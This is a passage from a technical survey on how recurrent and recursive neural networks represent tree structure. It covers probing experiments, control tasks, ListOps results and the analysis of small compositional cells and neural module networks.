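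The ungrammatical expressions had vectors very different from those of the valid expressions and from each other. Havrylov and colleagues could tell valid from invalid expressions with 99.99 per cent accuracy by measuring how similar each vector was to that of one randomly chosen valid expression from the training data. Among the invalid expressions, only those missing their final closing bracket resembled valid ones. The researchers explain that the parser had often processed such incomplete expressions during training, as partial results on the way to complete ones.

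The cell's vectors gave no such signal. Even when Havrylov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate valid from invalid expressions, it reached only 75 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. They conclude that the parser captures most of the syntactic information. This is consistent with the parser finding the lists and the cell evaluating what it receives.

This test is good evidence against the cell doing the parsing in this particular network, but it has limits. It used the vector for the whole expression. Once the cell has evaluated a list, it no longer needs the list's brackets, so it could have tracked them earlier and discarded them by the last merge. Testing vectors from the middle of the expression, while lists are still open, would reveal more. A more powerful classifier might also have found more in the cell's vectors than the simple one did.

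The network had also apparently found the right trees, so its cell had little to correct. The result does not apply to a network with poor trees, such as the greedy one that barely outperformed random merging. The same comparison is impossible in Gumbel Tree-LSTM, because its parser has no vectors of its own.

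## What recurrent networks' hidden states encode about trees

Override is hard to observe in a latent-tree model because both the tree and the cell's response to it change from one input to the next. An RNN's tree never changes, so any other structure the network follows must be in its hidden state. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea cite a 2015 experiment as the precedent for override. Most of the other experiments on the question date from 2017 to 2020 and use networks small enough to examine closely.

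### A logic language with brackets

In *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015) wanted to explain why networks built around trees had at best slightly outperformed networks that read from left to right. One possible reason was that LSTMs find and use the tree structure without being given it.

They tested this with the logical inference task that *Ordered Memory* later used. The network picks which of seven relations, such as equivalence, contradiction or entailment, holds between two formulas. The variable p3, for example, entails "p3 or p2". Only brackets determine what an operator applies to. The formulas "not (p1 or p2)" and "(not p1) or p2" have the same words in the same order, but if p1 and p2 are both true, the first is false and the second is true.

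Three recursive networks used the brackets to build their trees. The LSTM received the brackets as ordinary symbols, each with its own learned vector, so it had the same information but had to learn what the brackets meant. Every network encoded the two formulas separately, and a classifier compared the two final vectors.

Bowman and colleagues grouped the formula pairs by the number of operators in the longer formula, from 0 to 12. They trained the networks on formulas with up to three, four or six operators and tested them on larger ones. A sudden drop in accuracy just above the training size would suggest that a network relied on the particular structures it had seen, while a gradual decline would suggest that it had learned a general rule. Even a network with a general rule would decline, because any vector of fixed size and precision must fail at some length.

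When trained on formulas with up to six operators, the recursive networks got 98.4 to 98.9 per cent of the training data right and the LSTM got 94.8 per cent. When trained on up to four, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 10 per cent at the first unseen size, compared with 4.4 per cent for the next worst network. Training on up to six operators cut the LSTM's drop at the first unseen size to 3 per cent. A network that ignored word order scored below 60 per cent even on formulas with four operators, so the LSTM was using more than word counts.

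The LSTM therefore behaves as if it used the structure of the formulas, even for formulas larger than any in its training data. Bowman and colleagues measured only the LSTM's answers, not its hidden states, so the experiment does not show how it arrives at those answers. They also tried a plain RNN without gates, but left out its results because it learned even the training data badly. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea write that "even simple RNNs" can model other trees, but the evidence they cite is for LSTMs.

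An LSTM and a recursive network differ in more than their trees. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea later made a cleaner comparison on the same kind of logic task by using the same cell, the Gated Recursive Cell, with different trees. They trained each network on formulas with up to six operators. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over three runs.

| Trees | 8 operators | 10 operators | 12 operators | Withheld pattern |
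|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 97.1 | 95.3 | 93.7 | 97.4 |
| Left to right | 93.0 | 88.5 | 80.6 | 83.2 |
| Learned by a greedy parser | 93.5 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 89.3 |

The last column shows results on formulas in which "and" comes directly before a bracketed "not" phrase, all of which were removed from training. Left-to-right merging is 4 points behind the gold trees at eight operators and 13 points behind at twelve. The cell can compensate considerably for an unsuitable tree, but less so as the formulas grow.

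### Two strategies for nested arithmetic

To find out what a recurrent network does internally, researchers need specific guesses about what its hidden state might contain. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, chose a task that makes such guesses easy to state. Their networks read bracketed additions and subtractions of whole numbers from −10 to 10 and output the result.

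There are at least two ways to do this from left to right. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. When a new bracket opens, it puts the unfinished result aside and comes back to it when the bracket closes. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives, reversing the sign where a minus stands before a bracket. For the expression (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)), the strategies give these values:

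| Point in the expression | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| after 8 | 8 | 8 |
| after 5 | 5 | 3 |
| after 7 | −2 | 10 |
| after 2 | −4 | 12 |
| after the last bracket | 12 | 12 |

The cumulative strategy in effect calculates 8 − 5 + 7 + 2. It has to keep track of which sign applies outside each open bracket, but it never has to set a number aside.

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are RNNs with gates like an LSTM's but a simpler design. Each GRU's hidden state had only 15 dimensions. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test expressions contained up to nine. Most of the GRUs generalised well, with errors that grew slowly as expressions got longer.

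Hupkes and colleagues then trained probes on the best GRU. A probe is a small classifier or regression model trained to read a chosen property from the hidden states while the network stays fixed. One probe was trained to read the value that the recursive strategy predicts at each step, and another to read the cumulative value. Both were linear, so they could only multiply each number in the state by a weight and add up the results. The researchers wanted probes too simple to do the arithmetic themselves.

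On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.95 with the values predicted by the cumulative strategy and 0.52 with those predicted by the recursive one. A probe could also decode whether the next number should be added or subtracted, with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93 per cent for nine. The 0.52 correlation is weak evidence that the GRU partly used the recursive strategy, because the two strategies agree at some points, such as the first and last rows of the table. A state that held only a running total would probably also show some correlation with the recursive values.

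If the GRU does keep a running total, it follows the brackets correctly without computing the value of any bracketed part. In the example, the cumulative strategy gets the right answer without computing −2, although the gold tree has a node for (5 − 7) and a reader would expect the network to compute its value. The strategy depends on the expressions having only addition and subtraction, and it would not work for an operator such as MAX in ListOps.

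Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. The GRU made much larger errors on right-branching expressions, such as (9 − (4 − (6 − 2))), than on left-branching ones, and the cumulative probe did poorly on them too. Right-branching expressions should be easy for the cumulative strategy, because all the brackets close at the end, when there are no numbers left to add and it no longer needs the signs it stored for outer brackets. The values read out by the probes also changed gradually instead of jumping whenever a number arrived.

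### Subject–verb agreement

English doesn't bracket its constituents, but some of its rules depend on them. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb agrees with "boy", not with the closer noun "cars". To predict "greets" correctly, an LSTM trained to predict the next word has to retain the subject's number through "near the cars".

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the units that an LSTM uses to choose the correct verb form. A unit is one position in the hidden state. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and had learned only to predict words in Wikipedia text. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

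Two units mattered most for matching the verb to a singular or plural subject. Without unit 988, accuracy fell from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent in sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where guessing would give 50 per cent. Without unit 776, it fell from 92 to 48 per cent in sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy". Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. Removing either made little difference in short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", where other units can supply the number of the subject.

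The two number units have to store the subject's number at the right moment and ignore other nouns until the verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units track the syntax and control this. They trained a linear probe to predict depth, the number of constituents open at each word. Depth tends to rise during a sentence, so a probe could do well from the word's position alone, and they therefore balanced the test sentences to make depth and position unrelated. The probe still explained 85 per cent of the variation in depth.

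The activity of unit 1150, one of the units with a large weight in this probe, rises between the subject and its verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause with another verb separates them. The unit also has exceptionally strong connections to both number units. While it is active, it pushes their forget gates towards keeping their stored information and closes their input gates to new information. These connections are part of the network, so they are better evidence that it uses the syntactic information than a probe's success would be. When Lakretz and colleagues removed the syntax units as a group, accuracy also fell in most of the tested sentence types that had a noun between subject and verb.

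Unit 1150 responds to grammatical structure that the left-to-right network's merging order does not contain, though it tracks much less than a parse tree. It marks the stretch between a subject and its verb, but its activity alone doesn't determine how the words inside that stretch are grouped.

### Memory for nested structure

An RNN can follow nested structure only if its hidden state can store every clause or bracket that is still open. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) calculated how much memory this takes for strings of correctly nested brackets, with k types of bracket and at most m open at any time. The limit on depth is realistic for language, since English speakers rarely embed clauses in the middle of one another more than three deep.

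When m brackets are open, there are k^m possible combinations, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. A network that generates exactly the valid strings has to tell all of them apart. If its state has d units with p bits each, it can take on 2^(dp) different values, which gives a lower limit:

2^(dp) ≥ k^m, so d ≥ m × log₂ k / p

Hewitt and colleagues proved that RNNs can get within a constant factor of this limit. An LSTM needs at most

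d = 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m

units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and a plain RNN needs twice as many. With 100,000 types of bracket, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of three, the LSTM needs 3 × 3 × 17 − 3 = 150 units. The straightforward alternative, with a separate unit for every possible state, would take about 10²⁰.

Their LSTM divides its memory into m slots and uses them as a stack. When a bracket opens, the input gate lets the new symbol into only the first free slot, and the forget gate preserves the others. When a bracket closes, the forget gate clears the last occupied slot. The output gate exposes only the most recent open bracket, because the network has to match that one next. The gates alone manage this memory, and a Tree-LSTM has gates of the same kind, so a cell that merges along a left-branching tree could keep such a stack too.

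These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives, on up to 128 types of bracket and depths of three and five. After 20 million symbols of training, the average error in predicting a closing bracket was below 0.0001, even on strings longer than any in training. With 128 types and a depth of five, there are 34 billion ways to fill the stack, so an LSTM with 100 units could not have learned each one separately.

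Remembering which brackets are open is easier than evaluating what is inside them. In ListOps, tracking an open MAX, MIN or SUM_MOD list takes about five bits, enough to store which of the three operators it uses and which of ten values it has reached so far. Tracking twenty such lists would take about 100 bits, which 128 units could hold at one bit each, though MED lists would need more. This estimate fits the finding that much wider LSTMs hardly did better on the task.

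More recent theory deals with the evaluation itself. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, study questions that have the form of a tree. Every node v has a vector xv. The answer A(v) at the bottom of the tree is the vector itself, and each higher node selects one of its children's answers:

A(v) = the child's answer A(u) for which ⟨A(u), xv⟩ is largest

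Here ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying two vectors position by position and adding the results. Working out whether a logical formula is true is a special case. The network receives the nodes one by one, with information about their place in the tree, so it does not have to infer the tree's structure itself.

Yehudai and colleagues proved that the order of the nodes makes an enormous difference. For a balanced tree with n nodes, some orders force an RNN to store an amount of information proportional to n, which is as bad as remembering the entire input. With a well-chosen order, the required size grows only with the logarithm of n. They describe the best case with a number they call the memory rank. It is 0 for a node without children, and for a node whose two children have ranks a and b, with a at least as large as b, it is

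max(a, b + 1)

A balanced tree with eight leaves has a rank of 3. A tree that branches entirely to one side has a rank of 1, however many leaves it has, because one child at every node is a leaf. To keep the number of waiting results to this minimum, the network has to receive the child with the higher rank first.

A sentence or an arithmetic expression arrives in a fixed order, which may require a network to store more than another order would. In (9 − (4 − (6 − 2))), the simple child always comes first, so a network that evaluates brackets from the inside out has to store 9, 4 and 6 until it reaches the 2. This may partly explain why the GRU had trouble with right-branching expressions, although a purely cumulative strategy would avoid the problem. In a latent-tree model, the parser's choice of tree similarly affects how much the model has to store.

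Yehudai and colleagues leave open what networks learn in practice. Their lower bound on memory depends only on the network passing a fixed-size state from one input to the next, so it should also apply to state-space models, a newer family of networks that do the same.

### Tensor products

A probe for depth or for a running total measures only one property. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tried to account for a network's whole final vector. They started from an older proposal for storing symbols in vectors, which gives each item, or filler, a role that describes its place in the structure. In the sequence 5, 2, 4, the filler 5 could have the role "first", 2 the role "second" and 4 the role "third".

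Fillers and roles each have a vector, f and r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of all the products of a number from f with a number from r. Adding up these tables gives a representation of the whole sequence:

f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + … + fn ⊗ rn

McCoy and colleagues flattened the resulting table into a single list of numbers, applied one more linear step, and adjusted all the vectors until the result was as close as possible to the vectors of a trained RNN. Each set of roles is a hypothesis about the RNN. If roles that count from the left match closely, the RNN probably stores items by their distance from the start. If roles based on positions in a tree match better, it probably stores something about the tree.

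To measure the match, they used networks with an encoder that turns a sequence of up to six digits into a vector and a decoder that produces an output from that vector. They replaced the encoder with their approximation and left the decoder unchanged. If the decoder still gives the right output, the approximation must preserve the information the decoder uses, which an ordinary probe cannot establish. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs for a left-to-right encoder and decoder.

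| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Position in a tree | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sequence | 87 | 11 | 99 | 25 | 0 |
| Reverse it | 6 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Sort it | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 | 89 |
| Alternate between its two ends | 27 | 18 | 99 | 36 | 0 |

The encoder has the same design and reading direction in every row, but its vectors are organised differently for different tasks. For sorting, where the original order is irrelevant, the approximation works almost as well without positions. McCoy and colleagues conclude that RNNs learn to represent structure only when the task requires it.

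Another experiment combined left-to-right encoders with decoders that produce their output along a tree, which a fixed rule determined from the values of the digits. Tree positions gave the best approximation, even though the encoder still read from left to right. Of the RNN experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing a hidden state organised along a different tree from the one the merges follow.

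On real sentences, the evidence for structure was much weaker, including in SPINN, a recursive network trained on natural language inference, and in another recursive network trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. McCoy and colleagues trained a classifier on each network's sentence vectors and checked how often it made the same decision when given the approximation instead. For inference, SPINN's agreement was 76 per cent with tree positions, 72 with positions counted from the left and 58 with no positions. For the sentiment network, the figures were 67, 48 and 49 per cent. On average over three other tasks, tree positions were at most two points better than no positions.

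SPINN builds its vector along a tree, but a description that uses only each word's position from the left reproduces the classifier's decisions almost as well. The vector apparently retains little of the tree, at least in a form this method can detect. McCoy and colleagues suggest that such vectors hold mostly an unordered collection of words with some incomplete structural information. They point out that the networks may also use a set of roles nobody tested. Comparing matched pairs of sentences revealed somewhat more structure in all the networks.

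### What a successful probe establishes

A probe that accurately predicts the depth of a parse tree from a network's hidden states may be computing part of the answer itself, because it was trained on labelled examples. If the states preserve the words of the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data could learn to parse, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence that the network computes tree depth.

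Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Each word keeps the same label wherever it appears, so the probe can learn the labels, but only by memorising them, because they are unrelated to what the network learned from language. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

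Their main tests used part-of-speech tagging and ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the second could also memorise most of the random ones. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with a hidden layer scored 93 per cent on a random rule and 92.3 per cent on real grammar.

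High selectivity is not a guarantee either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74 per cent on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be encoded in a network's states, which the selectivity method depends on.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still recommends control tasks, a standard precaution in which a probe is compared with one trained on random labels. Researchers also adapt control tasks to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states of a language model will lead to a correct answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do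 well just by detecting a state's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than the control probes.

Hupkes and colleagues did not use control tasks, but their results are somewhat less open to the same objection because their probes were linear and the cumulative probe did far better than a recursive probe of the same kind. The GRU's output layer is also linear, so the network must store its final answer in a form that a linear probe can read.

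Control tasks help to establish that information is in the hidden states, but they do not show that the network uses it. Lakretz and colleagues found that their two number units almost always held the correct number, even when the LSTM preferred the wrong verb form, so a probe on those units would have found the correct number despite the network's error. They suspect interference from other units that store only the number of the latest noun. To find out whether information affects the answer, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes, as Lakretz and colleagues did when they set units to zero.

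### From recurrent networks to recursive cells

An RNN is a recursive network with a fixed tree, so these results include actual cases of a network overriding its tree. The evidence applies almost directly to RL-SPINN, whose trees on natural language inference were nearly all left-branching. Those trees reveal as little about how the network grouped the words as an LSTM's reading order does.

The inference is weaker for a latent-tree model with more varied trees. Each merge in an RNN adds a single symbol, while a cell that follows arbitrary trees may have to combine two unfinished pieces, which is harder to learn. The cell may also have less need to learn this, since the parser can change the tree instead. McCoy and colleagues concluded that RNNs represent structure only when the task requires it, which also suggests that the inference is weaker here.

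None of these experiments measures how often the cell in a latent-tree model overrides its parser. Accuracy alone isn't enough to estimate this, because some tasks hardly depend on the tree. An estimate would require hidden states from inside the tree, evidence that they follow a different grouping from the parser's, and a test of whether that grouping affects the answer.

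## What a correct tree leaves unexplained

Even if a recursive network receives the correct tree for every input, its cell can combine the vectors wrongly.

### Longer lists than in training

The ListOps network that Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained with gold trees was nearly perfect even on expressions of 1,000 symbols. It did much worse when lists had more than five items, the most it had seen in training. The table gives the median percentage of correct answers over three runs.

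| Trees | Original test set | 10 items per list | 15 items per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 99.95 | 80.5 | 79 |
| Ordered Memory | 99.88 | 84.15 | 75.05 |
| Beam search | 99.39 | 77.1 | 63.7 |
| Soft merges | 99.82 | 65.45 | 45.1 |
| Random | 70.56 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
| Left to right | 84.05 | 37.35 | 30.1 |

The expressions with longer lists had 100 to 1,000 symbols and nested at most ten deep, while training expressions nested up to 20 deep, so neither length nor depth can explain the gold-tree network's errors. Its trees were correct by construction, so the errors come from the functions it learned, mainly the cell, because the classifier acts only once per expression. Training on 100,000 new expressions instead of about 75,000 didn't help. The network then scored 76.95 per cent with ten items and 77.1 per cent with 15, although the new expressions also nested less deeply.

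These scores probably overstate the cell's ability, because the answer to a long list is easier to guess. The largest of ten random digits is 9 about 65 per cent of the time, and the largest of 15 is 9 about 79 per cent of the time. A network that read only the first operator and guessed from it would be right about 28 per cent of the time with five random digits, 42 per cent with ten and 49 per cent with 15. These estimates ignore nested lists, but easier guessing may explain why the network with random trees did no worse with 15 items than with ten.

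Many of the cell's mistakes also don't change the final answer. For example, if a MAX list contains an inner list and nine random digits, at least one of those digits is a 9 in 61 per cent of cases, and then the inner list's result makes no difference.

The network in *Ordered Memory* did better than the gold-tree network with ten items per list, although it had to find its own trees. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea conclude that its performance is "not due to just better parsing", since no parser can improve on the gold trees. Its cell can't be the whole reason either, because all the networks in the table use the same type of cell. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that its memory may suit longer lists. However, its lead over the gold-tree network is uncertain. It averaged 83.2 per cent over three runs against 81.2 for the gold-tree network, and each network's runs varied by more than two points.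 With 15 items per list, the gold-tree network was ahead.

With 10 items, the beam search model came within 3.4 points of the gold-tree network, so its errors probably come more from the cell than from the parser. With 15 items, the gap was 15.3 points, which suggests that its parser also began to fail. The comparison is indirect because each network trained its own cell.

A large improvement in the trees can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In the best runs of RL-SPINN that Nangia and Bowman analysed, the version with 48-number vectors produced trees with an F1 of 32.1 against the gold trees and got 62.3 per cent of its answers right. With 128-number vectors, the F1 rose to 71.1 but accuracy rose only to 64.8 per cent. Nangia and Bowman suspect that latent-tree models keep changing their parsing strategy during training, which would leave the cell without a stable set of trees to learn from.

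### Two cells that agree on short lists

A constructed example shows how a cell can make errors even when the tree is correct. In a MAX list, the cell only has to store the largest item so far, but in a MED list it has to store nearly all of them. It can store slightly less by dropping a 0 and a 9 together, since they cancel out in the median.

Suppose that one cell counts how often each digit has occurred, while another has room for five items and drops the oldest when a sixth arrives. Both process [MED 1 2 1 8 9 7 2 ] along the gold tree:

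| Items merged so far | Kept by the cell that counts | Kept by the cell with five places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 1 8 9 | 1 1 2 8 9 | 1 1 2 8 9 |
| 1 2 1 8 9 7 | 1 1 2 7 8 9 | 1 2 7 8 9 |
| 1 2 1 8 9 7 2 | 1 1 2 2 7 8 9 | 1 2 7 8 9 |
| answer | 2 | 7 |

The cells agree on every list of up to five items, so the ListOps training data doesn't favor the cell that counts. Someone who saw only the trees and the training accuracy couldn't tell the cells apart.

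SUM_MOD needs only one running value, but a cell could still learn it in a way that fails on longer lists. The sum of five digits is at most 45, so a cell could store the full sum and learn which digit to return at the closing bracket for each number up to 45. The sum of 15 digits can reach 135, and the cell would not have learned which digit to return for most of the new totals.

Nangia and Bowman write that every ListOps operator needs only a constant amount of memory. This is true of their data because the lists are short, but the median needs more memory as lists grow. There are 3,003 possible collections of up to five digits, 184,756 of up to ten, and about 3.3 million of up to 15. Cancelling a 0 against a 9 removes only some of them.

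Ray Chowdhury and Caragea report a single accuracy for all four operators, so their results don't show whether the median causes most of the errors. The closest evidence comes from small Transformers. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) measures how large a model has to be before it learns each operation. MAX and MIN were the easiest, the median was intermediate, and modular addition was among the hardest, needing about ten times as many parameters as the easiest. Difficulty therefore doesn't depend on memory alone. But the lists had at most three items, too few for the median's need for memory to matter much, and the models wrote out intermediate steps.

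Both and colleagues also found that models can perform the same operation using different representations of the numbers. In models that learned only addition, the number vectors had weak, noisy structure. Models that also learned multiplication had vectors that separated odd numbers from even ones, and they could learn addition at much smaller sizes. A tree for a sum would look the same in either case.

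### The same trees with different cells

The design of the cell limits what it can learn to do at each merge. Castellana and Bacciu (2020), in *Generalising Recursive Neural Models by Tensor Decomposition*, start from the way most recursive networks combine the children h1 to hL of a node with label x:

h = σ(W·x + U1·h1 + … + UL·hL + b)

Each child adds a term to the sum that doesn't depend on the other children. A 7 adds the same term whether it joins an unfinished MAX list or an unfinished MIN list. Only the function σ, applied afterwards, can make the effect of the 7 differ between the two cases.

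The alternative is a tensor, which has a separate weight for every product of numbers from different children, so it can represent direct interactions between them. But its size grows exponentially with the number of children. With five children and vectors of ten numbers, it needs about a million weights. Castellana and Bacciu propose shrinking the vectors first and then applying a small tensor. All three kinds of cell can use the same tree.

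Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, compared cells on identical trees. Their networks always merge neighbouring pairs in a balanced tree, whatever the input. One used the Gated Recursive Cell, and another used a new cell whose design pushes it towards being associative, which means that

R(R(a, b), c) = R(a, R(b, c))

An example is a cell that records whether a stretch of ones and zeros contains an odd or an even number of ones. Two odd stretches combine into an even one, and an odd and an even stretch combine into an odd one. Every possible tree over 1 1 0 1 gives "odd". If a latent-tree model learned an associative cell, its trees would still record its merges, but replacing them with any others would not change its answers.

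Pert and colleagues trained both networks on 21 simple pattern-recognition tasks, using inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of up to 500. The new cell got every test answer right on 18 of the tasks. On one task, checking brackets nested up to four deep, it scored 100 per cent and the Gated Recursive Cell scored 84.6 per cent, although both used the same balanced trees.

On ListOps, by contrast, the Gated Recursive Cell did better than the new cell. Both were trained on lists of up to nine items nested up to three deep. On similar expressions, the Gated Recursive Cell averaged 84.1 per cent and the new cell 74.7. With up to 14 items per list, both lost five points, though this test also included longer expressions. Nesting up to five deep lowered the scores far more, to 49.6 and 45.9 per cent. A balanced tree doesn't follow the boundaries of the lists, so on this task the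 cell also had to work out which numbers belonged together. Adding a penalty for departing from associativity improved the new cell's results.

### Opening a very small cell

Hupkes and colleagues opened a recursive cell and described its solution step by step. Their recursive network had the same task as their GRUs, bracketed additions and subtractions, but received the correct tree. Each merge takes a left-hand number, an operator and a right-hand number:

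p = tanh(W·[x1, x2, x3] + b)

Each vector has only two numbers, so the whole cell has 14 learned numbers, 12 in W and two in b. The networks learned by deciding whether the first of two expressions was smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. Six of eight networks reached 98 to 99 per cent accuracy on expressions with up to nine numbers. The other two stayed at chance, despite having the same correct trees.

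With two-number vectors, one can plot everything the cell does on a flat surface. Hupkes and colleagues describe a merge in the best network as three operations:

1. **Project.** The matrix W has a separate part for each of the three inputs. The word vectors for the numbers lie along a diagonal line in no obvious order. After multiplication by W they are in order, and left-hand and right-hand numbers lie in almost perpendicular directions. "Plus" and "minus" move to roughly opposite positions.
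2. **Sum.** The cell adds the three projected vectors and b. The result lies near the horizontal axis for an addition and near the vertical axis for a subtraction.
3. **Squash.** The function tanh forces both coordinates into the range from −1 to 1. It barely changes a small coordinate, turning 0.3 into 0.29, but it turns both 3 and 4 into almost exactly 1.

After an addition, the horizontal coordinate is therefore close to 1, while the vertical one still varies with the result. After a subtraction, the vertical coordinate is close to 1 and the horizontal one varies. When Hupkes and colleagues plotted 2,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the points fell along these two lines.

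The vector for a phrase thus records both a value and the last operation. The expressions (1 + 1) and (5 − 3) both equal 2, but the network gives them vectors on different lines. A correct tree shows which numbers the network subtracted, but not how it arranges these vectors.

The cell also has to take its own output as input. Word vectors and phrase vectors lie in different places, but W maps both to the same two perpendicular directions, so the cell can process a finished bracket the same way as a single number. The network's errors grew with the depth of the tree, whichever way it branched. Squashing may contribute, since it slightly distorts large values at every merge.

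The 2026 paper *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* separates a model's wiring from its computational behaviour, and defines faithfulness in terms of the intermediate activations that an explanation gives for each layer. A printed tree describes the wiring but gives no activations. This analysis adds a description of the behaviour (project, sum and squash) that predicts roughly where the vector for a new expression will lie.

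The analysis depended on conditions that few networks meet. The vectors were small enough to plot, and the researchers knew the correct value of every bracket. They also assumed that the tree determined what the cell computed at each node, and asked only how the cell computed it. That assumption is reasonable for a vector of two numbers, which has little room to store the parts of a bracket for later. A cell with hundreds of numbers has that room, so the assumption would need evidence. Hupkes and colleagues write that the method becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows, which is why they used probes for their GRUs.

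### How a phrase weights its parts

Phrases in English have no agreed value, so researchers have studied simpler properties of the cell, such as which part of a phrase contributes most. In *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) studied a network, trained on Penn Treebank trees, that generates a sentence and its tree together. Whenever the network completes a phrase, a composition function combines the parts into a single vector, as a recursive cell does, except that a phrase can have more than two parts.

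The first experiment tested whether composition matters. The network keeps three records: a stack of phrase vectors, the words so far and its own past actions. The words and actions are enough to reconstruct the tree, but only the stack uses the composition function. Without the stack, the network's perplexity (lower is better) was 113.1, almost the same as an ordinary LSTM's 113.4. With only the stack, it was 101.2. Having the tree barely helped the network predict words unless the network also composed vectors along it.

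Kuncoro and colleagues then built a version whose composition function displays its weights. For parts with vectors c1, c2 and so on, the network computes weights a1, a2 and so on that add up to 1, and combines the weighted sum m with a vector t for the type of phrase:

m = a1·c1 + a2·c2 + …

c = g ⊙ t + (1 − g) ⊙ m

The gate g determines how much comes from the type and how much from the parts. This version predicted words slightly better than the stack-only network and parsed almost as well. The table gives some of its weights.

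| Phrase | Weights |
|---|---|
| "the final hour" | the 0.00, final 0.18, hour 0.81 |
| "in" + noun phrase | in 0.93, noun phrase 0.07 |
| "handle" + noun phrase | handle 0.09, noun phrase 0.91 |
| "did" + "n't" + verb phrase | did 0.39, n't 0.60, verb phrase 0.01 |

The noun dominates in "the final hour", as most linguists would expect. In the verb phrase with "handle", the network gave over nine tenths of the weight to the object, although standard rules for finding the main word of a phrase all choose the verb. A treebank tree shows that "handle" and its object form a unit, but not that the unit's vector is built mostly from the object.

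To measure overall agreement, Kuncoro and colleagues treated the part of each phrase with the largest weight as its head and compared the resulting links between words with those given by two established sets of rules. The links matched 49.8 per cent of the time under the first set and 40.4 per cent under the second. Under the first set, the links of verbs were wrong about 90 per cent of the time, largely because of the weight on objects.

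These weights are more informative than most attention weights because the network adds up the parts in these proportions. But a weight of 0.09 doesn't prove that the verb hardly matters. The vectors may differ in size, the gate may replace some of the sum with a vector for the phrase type, and the rest of the network may respond strongly to a small component. The weights also come from the modified function. The original used a bidirectional LSTM, which may combine the parts differently.

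### Modules that don't do what their names say

A neural module network provides a more explicit plan than a parse tree. It translates a sentence into a program and runs a separate learned module for each step. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The program is a tree, and every node is named for what it should compute. The node find[dogs] should locate every dog in the picture, and filter[black] should keep the black ones. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did this.

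In the researchers' visual task, a network is given two images and decides whether a sentence describes them correctly. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so bad parsing couldn't cause the errors. For 536 examples, experts marked the objects each module should select, and the researchers calculated an F1 score between the experts' choices and the module's. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the network could select only from regions an object detector had proposed.

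| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting by simple addition | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counting with few learned numbers | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with words cut off from their context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate of these versions had by far the lowest module score. In one example, it counted three objects correctly even though the find module had assigned meaningless probabilities to most regions. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the counting module, which could see the image features directly. It could find and filter objects itself, so training did little to make the modules below it learn those tasks. A flexible recursive cell can similarly compensate for poor vectors from lower in the tree.

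Another problem arose because the network read the whole sentence before running any module, as a latent-tree model with a leaf encoder does. In "red car", the vector for "car" can already contain information about "red", so find[car] may return only red cars, leaving no other cars for the filter to remove. In another example, the find module missed every llama in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was searching for llamas that were eating. Hiding the other words corrected this.

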